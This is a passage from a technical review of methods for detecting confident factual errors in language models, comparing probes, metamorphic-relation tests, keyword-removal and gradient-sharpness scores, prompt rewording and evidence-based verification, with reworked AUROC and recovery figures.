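It is unclear how this experiment got 2,000 errors from base Mistral-7B, since the study's main comparison found only 97 confident errors for that model. The label "base" may be a mistake, because the paper elsewhere uses it for the instruction-tuned model, but that model made only 1,615 confident errors in the same series of experiments. The capped version made 1,480, and only the version with standard training exceeded 2,000, with 2,137.

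Huang and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. They may have run one set of 4,000 answers through all three versions, so that two of the columns partly measure how a model reacts to another model's errors. They may also have used a looser threshold or more questions. If they repeated some errors to reach 2,000, copies of the same answer could have ended up in both the training and test data and raised the scores. The scores for standard training, 0.74 to 0.80, are the safest to quote.

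The paper does not report probe results for each question set separately, so even the results in that column may partly reflect the shortcut of recognising PopQA's style of question.

### Truth or recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of the question, not whether its answer is true. If so, a probe should catch a guess about an unfamiliar subject but miss an error based on a strong but misleading association. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together, and it would reach that answer in much the same way as a correct one.

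To test this, they asked two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of 12,293 people. They then repeated each question while blocking the model's attention to the person's name, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. Attention is the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

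Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors were 16% of all errors. They were more common for well-known people, making up 14% of answers about the most-viewed people on Wikipedia and 1% of answers about the least-viewed.

Cheang and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of internal signal, separately for each type of error. The table also includes two output-based detectors for comparison. Each cell gives the AUROC for Llama, then for Mistral.

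| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.84 |

For associated errors, the probes score between 0.58 and 0.69 in Llama, or between 0.57 and 0.69 with Mistral included. The paper's summary gives a range of 0.48 to 0.69 for Llama, but the 0.48 comes from a detector that uses only the person's Wikipedia page views.

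Cheang and colleagues also report results at fixed thresholds for the last-token probe on Llama. At the strictest threshold, it catches 84% of unassociated errors and flags 4% of correct answers. For associated errors, it catches 43% and flags 23%. Training Llama itself to refuse also worked less well on associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

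The sorting rule explains part of this contrast. An error counts as unassociated if the name influenced it less than names influence the average correct answer, so a probe can find many of these errors by measuring that influence. Associated errors are selected for strong influence, so the same measurement doesn't help find them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule guarantees a difference in attention. They also perturbed the activations of the name and the last token directly, which again affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

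Neither account fully explains Wang's results. The figures needed for FinQA are in the filing the model has just read, so the probe is unlikely to be detecting whether the model recalls a fact from training. The probe also doesn't need a finished answer, since a version that reads only the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, scores 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers, at most 0.04 below the full probe. The probe probably detects questions the model tends to get wrong. Such a probe is useful for choosing which answers to review, but it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

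### Whether the mix of errors explains the disagreement

Associated errors and confident errors only partly overlap. Token probability cannot separate associated errors from correct answers, so the model must assign similar probabilities to both. But agreement between samples still scores 0.62 on associated errors, so some of them change when the model answers again. A confident subset could also contain many unassociated errors, because they are five times as common as associated errors.

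The results for Llama allow a rough estimate of the mix of error types among confident errors. If a filter keeps only answers above some token probability, and the probabilities in each group follow normal curves that match the AUROC scores of 0.49 and 0.86, we can calculate how many errors of each type pass. Averaging the last-token probe's scores of 0.69 and 0.93, weighted by those numbers, then predicts its AUROC on the confident errors.

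| Correct answers that pass | Associated errors that pass | Unassociated errors that pass | Associated share | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,140 | 1,820 | 39% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 720 | 470 | 61% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 300 | 70 | 82% | 0.73 |

The predictions range from 0.73 to 0.84, nearly the same range as the scores Tan, Huang and their colleagues measured on confident errors. So a probe that does badly on associated errors could still do fairly well on a confident subset, and the three sets of results need not conflict.

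This estimate is probably too high. Unassociated errors that pass a confidence filter are likely to resemble correct answers more than other unassociated errors do, which would make 0.93 too high for them. The two scores also come from separate probes, and when Cheang and colleagues trained on both types of error together, the score on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Replacing 0.93 with 0.80 lowers the predictions to between 0.71 and 0.76, below most of Tan and colleagues' results on a probe's own question set.

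The mix of errors therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Cheang and colleagues used the final layer for their last-token probe. The two studies also used different questions, and Tan and colleagues' scores may be higher because some correct answers were hesitant. A study could settle more by blocking attention to the subject to sort confident errors by type, then reporting the share of each type that probes catch, than by comparing averages again. No study appears to have done this. If the estimated trend is right, such a study would also show probes doing worse as the confidence threshold rises, because a stricter filter removes unassociated errors faster than associated ones.

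### New questions and new tasks

A probe's performance drops more on confident errors than on inconsistent ones when it is applied to a different question set. Tan and colleagues report that the mean score falls by 0.06 for confident errors and 0.02 for inconsistent ones. They conclude that confident errors are especially hard to detect across subjects.

Part of that loss may come from the amount of training data. Probes trained on SciQ score 0.08 lower on TriviaQA's confident errors than probes trained on TriviaQA itself. The loss in the other direction is 0.04. SciQ has far fewer errors to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, made 952 confident errors on SciQ and several thousand on TriviaQA. Training on equal numbers from each set would separate the effect of subject from that of training-set size.

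Wang found larger losses between two financial question sets, FinQA and TAT-QA. TAT-QA's questions are shorter and depend more on finding a figure than on calculating one. A probe trained on one set and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 and usually did worse than the output scores available on the new set. These losses apply to all answers, not only confident ones. When trained on TAT-QA itself, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.71 on confident answers, but each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors on that set. For two of the three models, that was too few to show that the probe did better than the output scores.

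Changing the prompt seems to matter less. Simhi and colleagues used one style of prompt to train probes to detect errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer, then tested the probes on errors produced by other styles. The scores stayed within 5% of those for probes trained on the style being tested. However, the question sets remained the same, and the test did not separate confident errors from hesitant ones.

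Some detectors that read activations may not work even on their original benchmarks. *PARALLAX* (2026) re-ran several such methods with corrected versions of their official code, and five scored close to chance on every question set. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was one of only two independent methods that consistently did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.88 across twelve models on the HaluBench benchmark. These scores also cover all errors, not just confident ones. One of the five that failed, the semantic entropy probe, estimates from a single answer how much repeated samples would vary. Even if it worked perfectly, it would miss confident errors, because repeated samples do not vary when the model makes them.

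A probe requires almost no extra computation because it reuses activations that the model already produces. But outside users need access to those activations to build one, so they cannot do it for a model they can reach only through a company's servers. The results on confident errors all come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

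## What relation and perturbation tests catch

Unlike a probe, a relation test can work from the model's answers alone, and an answer can fail the test even if the model gives it every time. Perturbation tests also change the input, but they measure how the change affects the model's probabilities or gradients, so they generally need an open model.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a condition that several inputs x₁, …, xₙ to a program f and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) must meet together. In the sine example, the condition is that f(x₁) = f(x₂) whenever x₂ = π − x₁. A violation proves that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. Meeting the condition proves very little, since a program that returned 0 for every input would also pass. A language model that has thoroughly learned a false claim can also pass, because all its answers fit the claim.

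MetaQA, the detector by Yang and colleagues, starts by having the model restate and negate a short factual answer in full sentences. For the aluminium answer, a restatement might be "The lightest widely used structural metal is aluminium", and a negation might be "Aluminium is not the lightest widely used structural metal".

Next, the model judges each sentence in a separate prompt, so that one verdict cannot influence another. It replies "yes", "no" or "not sure". A rejected restatement or an accepted negation scores 1, the opposite verdicts score 0, and "not sure" scores 0.5. The hallucination score is the average over all sentences, and MetaQA flags the answer if the score is at least 0.5. For example, if the model rejects four of five restatements, accepts three of five negations and replies "not sure" to another negation, the score is (4 + 3 + 0.5)/10, or 0.75.

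MetaQA is close to self-questioning, since the verdicts come from the model that gave the answer. It differs mainly in testing the same claim in several wordings, both affirmed and negated. A model that tends to agree with any statement would pass its own errors if it were given only restatements. If it also agrees with the negations, the answer's score rises to 0.5 and MetaQA flags it.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which scores an answer by how well repeated samples support it. They used TruthfulQA, HotpotQA and FreshQA, a set of questions that require up-to-date knowledge. They first added or updated correct answers for 238 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, because the original set left out many and some right answers would have been counted as errors.

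They report precision P and recall R, along with the share h of answers that are wrong. The false-alarm rate follows from these three numbers:

false-alarm rate = R × h × (1 − P) / (P × (1 − h))

The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with false-alarm rates calculated this way.

| Question set | Wrong answers | MetaQA: recall / false alarms | SelfCheckGPT: recall / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
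| TruthfulQA, revised | 18% | 46% / 4% | 22% / 3% |
| HotpotQA | 28% | 58% / 7% | 47% / 8% |
| FreshQA | 17% | 47% / 6% | 24% / 4% |

These figures cover all errors and are not separated by confidence, but they give a lower limit on the share of errors MetaQA catches when the samples mostly agree. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o made about 148 errors. SelfCheckGPT caught about 32 and missed 116, while MetaQA caught about 68. Even if those 68 include all 32 that SelfCheckGPT caught, the other 36 must be among the 116 it missed, so MetaQA caught at least 31% of the missed errors. MetaQA flagged about 24 correct answers in total, so its false-alarm rate on the correct answers that SelfCheckGPT let through was at most 4%. The same calculation for HotpotQA shows that MetaQA caught at least 22% of the errors SelfCheckGPT missed, with a false-alarm rate of at most 8%.

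A recovery of 31% would be higher than the estimates for most probes, but the rule for confidence here is very loose. SelfCheckGPT's threshold of 0.5 counts an answer as confident even when nearly half of the samples contradict it. Yang and colleagues also report running all the models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes even a weak preference look stable. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, sampling at 0.1 produces the first answer 98% of the time. Many of the 116 errors might therefore fail a stricter test of confidence.

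One example shows how a model can repeat an error that it rejects on inspection. Asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, a model answered about 10%, a popular myth. Repeated samples mostly agreed, and SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a score of 0.2. MetaQA gave it 0.75 because the model judged restatements of the answer false when it saw them separately.

The same example shows a weakness in MetaQA. One of the supposed negations was "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans", which restates the myth. The model correctly rejected it, but MetaQA counts rejecting a negation as support for the original answer. If the original answer were correct, the model would accept a faulty negation that restated it, and MetaQA would count that as a sign of error. Checking the negations with a second model could reduce both problems.

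MetaQA used about 1,590 tokens per question with GPT-4o, compared with about 1,890 for SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method, and about 100 for the answer alone. It also works on models that users can reach only through a company's servers.

### Removing the phrase that sways the answer

Tong and colleagues change the question instead of the answer. Their keyword test finds the phrase that most affects the answer, such as "Warner Bros. Records" in the Clapton question, removes it, and measures whether the model shifts towards the rival answer, in that case Rod Stewart.

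The test needs two candidate answers, the one the model gave and a rival. Let ℓ(y) be the average log-probability per token of answer y, given the question. The margin is

m = ℓ(given answer) − ℓ(rival)

The program divides the question into two-word phrases and neutralises each in turn by replacing its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input) with an average embedding. A phrase's effect is the margin with the phrase intact minus the margin with it neutralised, so a positive effect means the phrase supports the given answer. The program then deletes the phrase with the largest effect and repeats the procedure on the shortened question.

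The second round is needed because a phrase's strong influence on the answer is not itself a sign of error. In a separate analysis of phrases about prizes, education, jobs and similar facts, the average effect was 0.45 when the answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right. Right and wrong answers differ in how the model responds when the phrase is removed. In one question, the model chose Peter Higgs over the correct answer, Stephen Hawking, with a margin of 0.67, so the average probability per token was about twice as high for Higgs. Removing "received an honorary doctorate" reversed the margin to 0.33 in Hawking's favour. In another question, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka with a margin of 1.63. Removing the most influential phrase cut the margin to 0.01, leaving the two candidates almost tied.

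A further experiment supports this explanation. Tong and colleagues selected 91 errors in which one phrase favoured the wrong answer and another favoured the right one, then sampled new answers after neutralising each phrase.

| Change to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Phrase supporting the wrong answer neutralised | 52.4% |
| Random phrase of the same length neutralised | 38.0% |
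| Phrase supporting the right answer neutralised | 15.4% |

The random phrase had no effect on the share of right answers, so the improvement came from the choice of phrase, not from shortening the question. However, the model already gave the right answer in 38% of samples with no change, so many of these 91 errors would fail a test of agreement.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether frequent pairing in training text can cause such a pull. They invented 50 pairs of people and further trained three small models on sentences about them, varying how often each person appeared with a particular institution. In the test questions, the institution applied to both people, so it should not have affected which one the models chose. The models still favoured the person who had appeared with it more often in training. The effect was large in Ministral-3-3B and small in Llama-3.2-3B.

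The detector is a classifier that combines 127 numbers from the two rounds, including the changes in probability and summaries of the model's activations. The main test set is ScientistQA, in which the model chooses between two scientists. One subset contains only questions for which separate checks indicated that the model knew the relevant facts. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on this subset, the full set, GSM8K (arithmetic problems), and DROP (reading and simple calculation).

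| Detector | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, full | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword test | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

On the first subset, the keyword test beat every detector that used no outside information, though an evidence check with access to the scientists' profiles scored slightly higher. The keyword test scored 0.822 there for Mistral-7B and 0.861 for Qwen2.5-7B. It does worse when the model lacks the facts, because removing a misleading phrase then can't reveal a right answer. It also does worse on arithmetic, scoring 0.74 to 0.76 across the three models, probably because a mistake can build up over several steps instead of coming from one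 phrase.

Under the normal curves used earlier, a score of 0.910 corresponds to catching about half of the errors at a 3% false-alarm rate, 0.794 to catching 24% and 0.747 to catching 17%. These figures don't estimate recovery, because Tong and colleagues chose the subset by what the model knows, not by how confident it is. At least 57% of the subset's errors came back in at least five of six new samples, but Tong and colleagues don't report a separate score for these repeated errors.

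Semantic entropy's 0.518 is also weaker evidence than it looks. At least a quarter of the errors on known facts were unstable, meaning the wrong answer appeared in only two to four of the six samples. Semantic entropy should detect some of these errors unless many correct answers also vary, which is plausible when the model is choosing between two similar scientists.

#### What the removal adds

Much of the keyword test's score comes from activations that the model produces before any phrase is removed. A classifier that used only these scored 0.894 for Llama on the known-fact subset, and adding the changes in activations raised the score to 0.910. The gain was similar for Mistral, from 0.807 to 0.825, and larger for Qwen, from 0.762 to 0.853. The classifier also uses the rival answer's activations, which an ordinary probe does not, and this may explain part of its advantage over the other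 probes.

Removal helps more on unfamiliar subjects. Tong and colleagues trained the classifiers on scientists and tested them on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Adding the removal effects raised the scores from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama, from 0.695 to 0.832 for Mistral and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen. This is an advantage over ordinary probes, which often do worse on a new set of questions.

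The choice of phrase also matters more on new subjects. When the program neutralised random phrases instead of influential ones, Llama's score fell from 0.908 to 0.889 on the scientists and from 0.933 to 0.883 on the new subjects. Mistral's and Qwen's scores each fell by about 0.10 on the new subjects.

#### The need for a rival

The test needs a rival answer, which is a serious limitation in practice. In ScientistQA and this version of TriviaQA, the model chooses between two supplied names, one of which is correct, so whenever it is wrong, the rival is the right answer. Someone who asks an open question supplies no such pair. For GSM8K and DROP, Tong and colleagues had a language model write the alternative, but a capable model may often write the correct answer when the original is wrong, which could also help the detector.

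Without a rival answer, the test measures only how the probability of the given answer changes. The table compares the versions with and without a rival on the same questions.

| Question set | Llama, with / without rival | Mistral, with / without rival | Qwen, with / without rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known | 0.902 / 0.866 | 0.822 / 0.736 | 0.861 / 0.758 |
| TriviaQA | 0.965 / 0.896 | 0.964 / 0.943 | 0.909 / 0.885 |
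| GSM8K | 0.743 / 0.754 | 0.744 / 0.791 | 0.760 / 0.754 |
| DROP | 0.919 / 0.873 | 0.968 / 0.956 | 0.907 / 0.728 |

The version without a rival better indicates how the test would perform on open questions, and its scores on known facts, 0.74 to 0.87, are still well above chance. On arithmetic, dropping the rival either makes little difference or improves the scores. A full test takes about 2.7 seconds per question on a data-centre graphics processor because it scores about 74 altered versions of each question. Checking only the phrases that receive the most attention reduces the time to 1.7 seconds and lowers AUROC on Llama by less than 0.01.

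### Adding noise to the question

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* tests a different idea, that confident errors are more fragile than facts. Liew and colleagues suppose that a model learns a true fact from many contexts, so small changes to its weights hardly affect the answer, while an error memorised from a few sources should be easier to alter. They call the first case a flat minimum and the second a sharp one, after the shape of the training loss around the current weights.

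Measuring that shape directly is expensive, so they use gradients. The gradient g is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss on the model's own answer would change as each weight changes. The program computes g for the original question, using only the last layer and only the tokens of the main name in the answer. It then adds random noise to the question's embeddings and computes a new gradient g′ for the same answer. The score is

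S = ‖g‖ (1 − cos(g, g′))

where ‖g‖ is the length of the original gradient and the cosine measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. If ‖g‖ is 50 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 5. If noise turns the gradient so far that the cosine falls to 0.2, the score is 40. When Llama-3-8B named Oracle instead of Ceefax as the world's first teletext service, the score was 87. When it correctly named the troposphere as the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the score was 20.

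Liew and colleagues tested the score on answers that passed their loose filter for agreement. The table compares the score's AUROC with the highest AUROC among the six other detectors in each case.

| Model | Question set | Gradient score | Best other detector | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.698 | Semantic entropy, 0.687 | 0.010 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.737 | Token entropy, 0.622 | 0.115 |
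| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.702 | P(False), 0.675 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.719 | Discrete semantic entropy, 0.695 | 0.024 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.782 | Token entropy, 0.664 | 0.118 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.766 | Discrete semantic entropy, 0.761 | 0.005 |

The gradient score ranks first in all six cases, but its lead is large only on SQuAD. Under the normal curves, its scores of 0.70 to 0.78 correspond to catching 13% to 22% of confident errors at a 3% false-alarm rate. This is in the range of the better output-only detectors and the weaker probes.

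The gradient score's lead on SQuAD may depend on the use of BERTScore for grading. Liew and colleagues also graded the full question sets by word overlap, and with those labels the gradient score fell behind the best other detector on SQuAD for all three models tested (0.711 against 0.758 for Llama-2-7B). They blame the strictness of word overlap, which is reasonable, but BERTScore can also mislabel answers. They did not repeat the word-overlap comparison on the confident subset, where the lead is largest. One of their confident errors is the answer "GED" to a question about a certificate earned after high school, where the reference answer is "elementary school education certificate". Grading a few hundred confident answers by hand would show whether the lead is real.

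#### Sharpness or confidence

Liew and colleagues checked the theory by measuring sharpness directly for 50 correct answers and 50 confident errors, all with a probability above 80%. The errors were on average 2.5 times as sharp, and sharpness had a correlation of 0.855 with the gradient score. This supports a link between the score and sharpness, but both also depend on the model's confidence.

The loss for a token with probability p is −ln p, and the size of its slope with respect to that token's raw score is 1 − p, which is 0.20 at a probability of 0.80 and 0.01 at 0.99. So a less probable answer has a larger gradient, other things being equal. If the errors in the sample had probabilities closer to 80% and the correct answers closer to 100%, the errors would have higher scores even if noise affected both groups equally. Token entropy measures something similar, but over the whole answer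 instead of just the name. A fairer comparison would use the probability of the name alone.

The noise may also be too large for the theory, which concerns small changes. By default, it is 8 to 47 times as large as the question's embeddings, depending on the model. Liew and colleagues take the score's success under so much noise as evidence that sharpness is a large-scale feature. A simpler explanation is that the noise largely destroys the question, so the second gradient contains little information about it and most of the useful information comes from ‖g‖. Scoring answers by ‖g‖ alone would help show which explanation is right.

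The noise level also matters more than their text suggests. They say performance varies by less than 2%, but the table below shows much larger changes for Llama-2-7B on full question sets.

| Noise level | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.764 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.798 | 0.779 |

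On SQuAD, the score falls by 0.09 between the lowest noise level and the default, then rises by 0.11 at the highest. For Llama-3-8B, the score varies by less than 0.03 across noise levels. A copying mistake could explain the dip at the default level. Liew and colleagues also tried replacing the noise with added text, and their results for "Please answer this:" match the default noise results to four decimal places for both Llama models on all three question sets.

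Rare facts are likely to cause false alarms. As Liew and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have to memorise a true but obscure fact from only a few sources, just as it would memorise an error. They argue that flagging such facts is desirable when mistakes have serious consequences, because the knowledge is fragile. But they do not measure how often these false alarms occur, and a detector that mainly flags obscure subjects would withhold many correct answers. Reporting the false-alarm rate separately for well-known and obscure subjects would show whether a detector does this.

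### Whether rewording exposes confident errors

Rewording the prompt is a simpler test that needs no access to the model's internals. If a confident error depends on the exact wording, a reworded prompt may produce a different answer. The most relevant evidence comes from *HACK*, in which Simhi and colleagues collected confident errors under seven groups of everyday prompts and compared the groups in pairs. The prompts changed the instructions but not the question.

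On Natural Questions, the two groups shared 13% to 41% of their combined confident errors, depending on the model and the measure of confidence. Random sets of the same size, drawn from all the errors in each group, shared 4% to 14%.

Confident errors are not necessarily more persistent than errors in general. All errors together overlapped by 30% to 50%, more than the confident ones, because a confident error must not only be wrong under both prompts but also exceed the confidence threshold both times. The random sets show how much overlap to expect if confidence did not depend on the question.

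The overlap figures also understate how often a given error recurs. If two sets of errors are the same size and share a fraction s of their members, their overlap is s/(2 − s). An overlap of 13% then means that 23% of the errors in one set also appear in the other, and an overlap of 41% means that 58% do. So between 42% and 77% of the confident errors do not recur as confident errors under another group of prompts. A single rewording could catch at most that share, because some of those answers may still be wrong but with lower confidence.

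Rewording also changes some correct answers. Of the questions that the three base models had answered correctly six times out of six with a plain prompt, the everyday prompts led to wrong answers on 7% to 11% in Natural Questions and 4% to 5% in TriviaQA. A detector that flagged every change of answer would wrongly flag about the same share of these reliable answers. Requiring the answer to change under several rewordings would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

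Every error in *HACK* is on a question that the model answers correctly with the plain prompt, so comparing the two prompts would catch all of them by construction. The results therefore don't show how well rewording works in general. Errors on questions the model never answers correctly are harder to catch, since a different wording may produce the same falsehood. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA persist when the prompt changes, so a rewording test would probably miss many of the popular misconceptions in that set.

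## What checking against evidence catches

An evidence check can catch a falsehood that the model repeats however the question is worded, because the check's result depends on documents rather than the model's behaviour. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) write the score of such a check as D(y, E), where y is the text of the answer and E is the evidence. The score doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so "aluminium" gets the same score whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.40.

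Confidence can still affect the result if the system uses it to choose which answers to check. Searching takes time and money, so some systems search only when the model seems unsure. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes one that accepts a model's verdict on a claim without searching if the verdict is certain and logically stable. *Look It Up* (2025) considers a model's stated confidence as a signal for when to search the web, and finds it reasonably well calibrated in four models when search is off.

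A well-calibrated model can still make confident errors, and to catch them, a system has to check the model's confident answers. In the invented example, 10% of the 6,000 confident answers are wrong. A perfectly calibrated model could assign 90% confidence to all 6,000, and a system that searched only below 90% would check none of the 600 errors. The model's confidence after a search can't replace a check either, because in all four models, accuracy rose with search on but calibration got worse.

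### Coverage and catch rate

An evidence check has two steps. A search looks for a document that settles the question, and a verifier, the program that compares the answer with the document, decides whether to flag the answer. Let coverage c be the share of confident errors for which the search finds a settling document, and let the catch rate v be the share of those errors that the verifier flags. If the system passes every answer for which it finds no evidence,

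recovery = c × v

Suppose the search finds evidence that settles 360 of the 600 confident errors in the invented example, and the verifier flags two thirds of those. Coverage is 60%, the catch rate is 67%, and the check catches 240 of the 600 errors, a recovery of 40%. Recovery would rise to 60% with a perfect verifier and the same search, or to 67% with a perfect search and the same verifier.

The false-alarm rate is likewise the share of correct answers that the search settles, multiplied by the share of those that the verifier wrongly flags. If the search also settles 60% of the 5,400 correct answers, and the verifier wrongly flags 5% of those 3,240, the detector raises 162 false alarms, a rate of 3%.

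A system could instead flag every answer it finds no support for. Recovery would rise to 80%, because the 240 errors without evidence would count as caught. But the system would also flag the 2,160 correct answers without evidence, which would raise the false-alarm rate to 43%.

For each claim in an answer, the retrieval method in *HalluScan* multiplies the probability that a passage implies the claim by the passage's relevance, and takes the highest result as the claim's support. A claim that the passages contradict gets support near zero, but so does a true claim for which the search finds nothing. The method gave nearly the same score to every answer, and rated correct answers slightly more suspect than incorrect ones. This is weak evidence about retrieval in general, since the models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and answered 50 questions per subject area.

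### Supplied documents

Tong and colleagues tested a verifier without a search. They used MiniCheck, a published program that estimates how well a document supports a claim, and on ScientistQA they gave it full profiles of the scientists after the model had answered. One version scores the model's answer alone. The other also scores the rival answer and computes

suspicion = support(rival) − support(answer)

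The table gives the AUROC for answers by Llama-3.1-8B.

| Question set | Answer alone | Against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known | 0.717 | 0.926 |
| ScientistQA, full | 0.809 | 0.987 |
| TriviaQA | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.506 |
| DROP | 0.604 | 0.526 |

The comparison with a rival probably helps because some questions are harder for the verifier than others. Suppose it gives the right name a support of 0.9 and the wrong name 0.5 on an easy question, but only 0.4 and 0.1 on a hard one. By support alone, the wrong answer to the easy question looks better than the right answer to the hard one. Subtracting each answer's support from its rival's corrects this, giving a suspicion of 0.4 for that wrong answer and −0.3 for that right one.

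However, when the verifier is also given a rival answer on ScientistQA and TriviaQA, it only has to pick the better-supported of two names, one of which is correct. As with the keyword test, the scores without a rival are a better guide to open questions. Under the normal curves used earlier, the two ScientistQA scores without a rival correspond to catching 14% and 26% of errors at a 3% false-alarm rate, compared with 57% and 90% with a rival. These figures cover all errors, not only confident ones.

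MiniCheck does better on the full ScientistQA set than on the subset of questions whose facts the model has learned, whereas the keyword test does worse. The mix of errors may explain this. Tong and colleagues attribute 43% of errors on the full set to missing knowledge, which a profile supplies directly, but only 15% of errors on the subset. When the model has learned the facts and still errs, the wording of the question is often the cause, and it may cause the verifier to err too.

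The TriviaQA result is more surprising. MiniCheck scores 0.658 for the answer alone, lower than semantic entropy's 0.708 on the same questions. Evidence should be best at exposing learned falsehoods, and Tong and colleagues put 48% of the TriviaQA errors in that class, compared with 5% on the full ScientistQA set.

Weaker evidence is a likely reason. The ScientistQA questions are based on the same profiles that the verifier uses as evidence. Tong and colleagues do not clearly describe the evidence for TriviaQA, but their prompts appear to include retrieved passages, and MiniCheck may use the same ones. If so, it has to detect the model's mistake using passages that did not prevent it.

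Both versions are close to chance on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. MiniCheck compares statements and does not redo calculations, and the result of a sum may not appear in the text. DROP has the same problem, since many of its answers require counting or subtracting figures from a passage. Code that repeats the calculation would be a better check for such questions.

Tests that supply the right document give an approximate upper limit on recovery for a system that has to search, because they raise coverage close to 100%. If a verifier catches 26% of errors when given the right document, and a search finds such a document for 60% of errors, recovery falls to about 16%. Search results can also lower the catch rate, since they include irrelevant passages and pages about people with similar names. A verifier may work better with a short passage from a search than with a full profile, but this would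 rarely make up for the lost coverage.

### Searched documents

Su and colleagues tested verifiers that had to find their own evidence. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each answered 500 questions from each of six sets. A larger model graded the answers using reference answers and documents that were not given to the verifiers. The verifiers searched Wikipedia with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

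Two kinds of verifier judged the results: a language model that received the passages in its prompt, and a fine-tuned classifier built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Each searched once with the question alone and once with the question and the answer being checked. The table gives the AUROC on three of the sets, for Llama's answers and then for Qwen's, with token probability for comparison.

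| Detector | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, question only | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Language model, question and answer | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| BERT, question only | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| BERT, question and answer | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.69 |

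The PopQA results suggest that the verifier matters a great deal, although Su and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the right evidence, not the design of the verifier. With the same query, search method and collection of documents, the language model scored 0.51 on Llama's answers and the BERT classifier scored 0.83. Coverage should be about the same for both, so the gap must come mostly from how they evaluate the evidence.

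Part of the classifier's lead may come from the form of the questions rather than the evidence. PopQA's questions follow a few fixed patterns, and a trained classifier could learn which patterns a model tends to get wrong. Scoring the answers again without the passages would show how much the passages contribute.

Adding the model's answer to the query raised the AUROC in 15 of 24 comparisons across the six question sets, but lowered it in all four comparisons on PopQA. A query that contains a wrong name may bring up pages about the wrong person. The drop on PopQA is a particular concern for catching confident errors, because most of those that tuned Mistral-7B made in tests by Huang and colleagues were on PopQA.

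When the search finds nothing relevant, a verifier may flag a correct answer or pass a wrong one, as two of Su and colleagues' examples show. One model correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film about the Grinch. Searching with the question alone found nothing about Momsen, and the verifier flagged the answer. Another model credited the theme of the television series *S.W.A.T.* to Michel Legrand and Al Burton, but Barry De Vorzon wrote it. The search again found nothing relevant, and the verifier passed the answer. In both cases, adding the answer to the query brought up the right page, and the verifier then judged correctly.

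These verdicts without evidence distort any estimate of how many confident errors the check catches. A flag can count as a success even when the check found no evidence, and the verifier may be relying on its own memory, which could contain the same falsehood. Su and colleagues' improved design lets the verifier answer "not enough information". The design then uses the model's uncertainty instead, which is little help in detecting a confident error.

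No 2025 or 2026 evaluation of search-based verification seems to split its results by sampling agreement or token probability, although one may exist. Su and colleagues come close because they ran sampling and probability detectors on the same answers and could sort their results by confidence.

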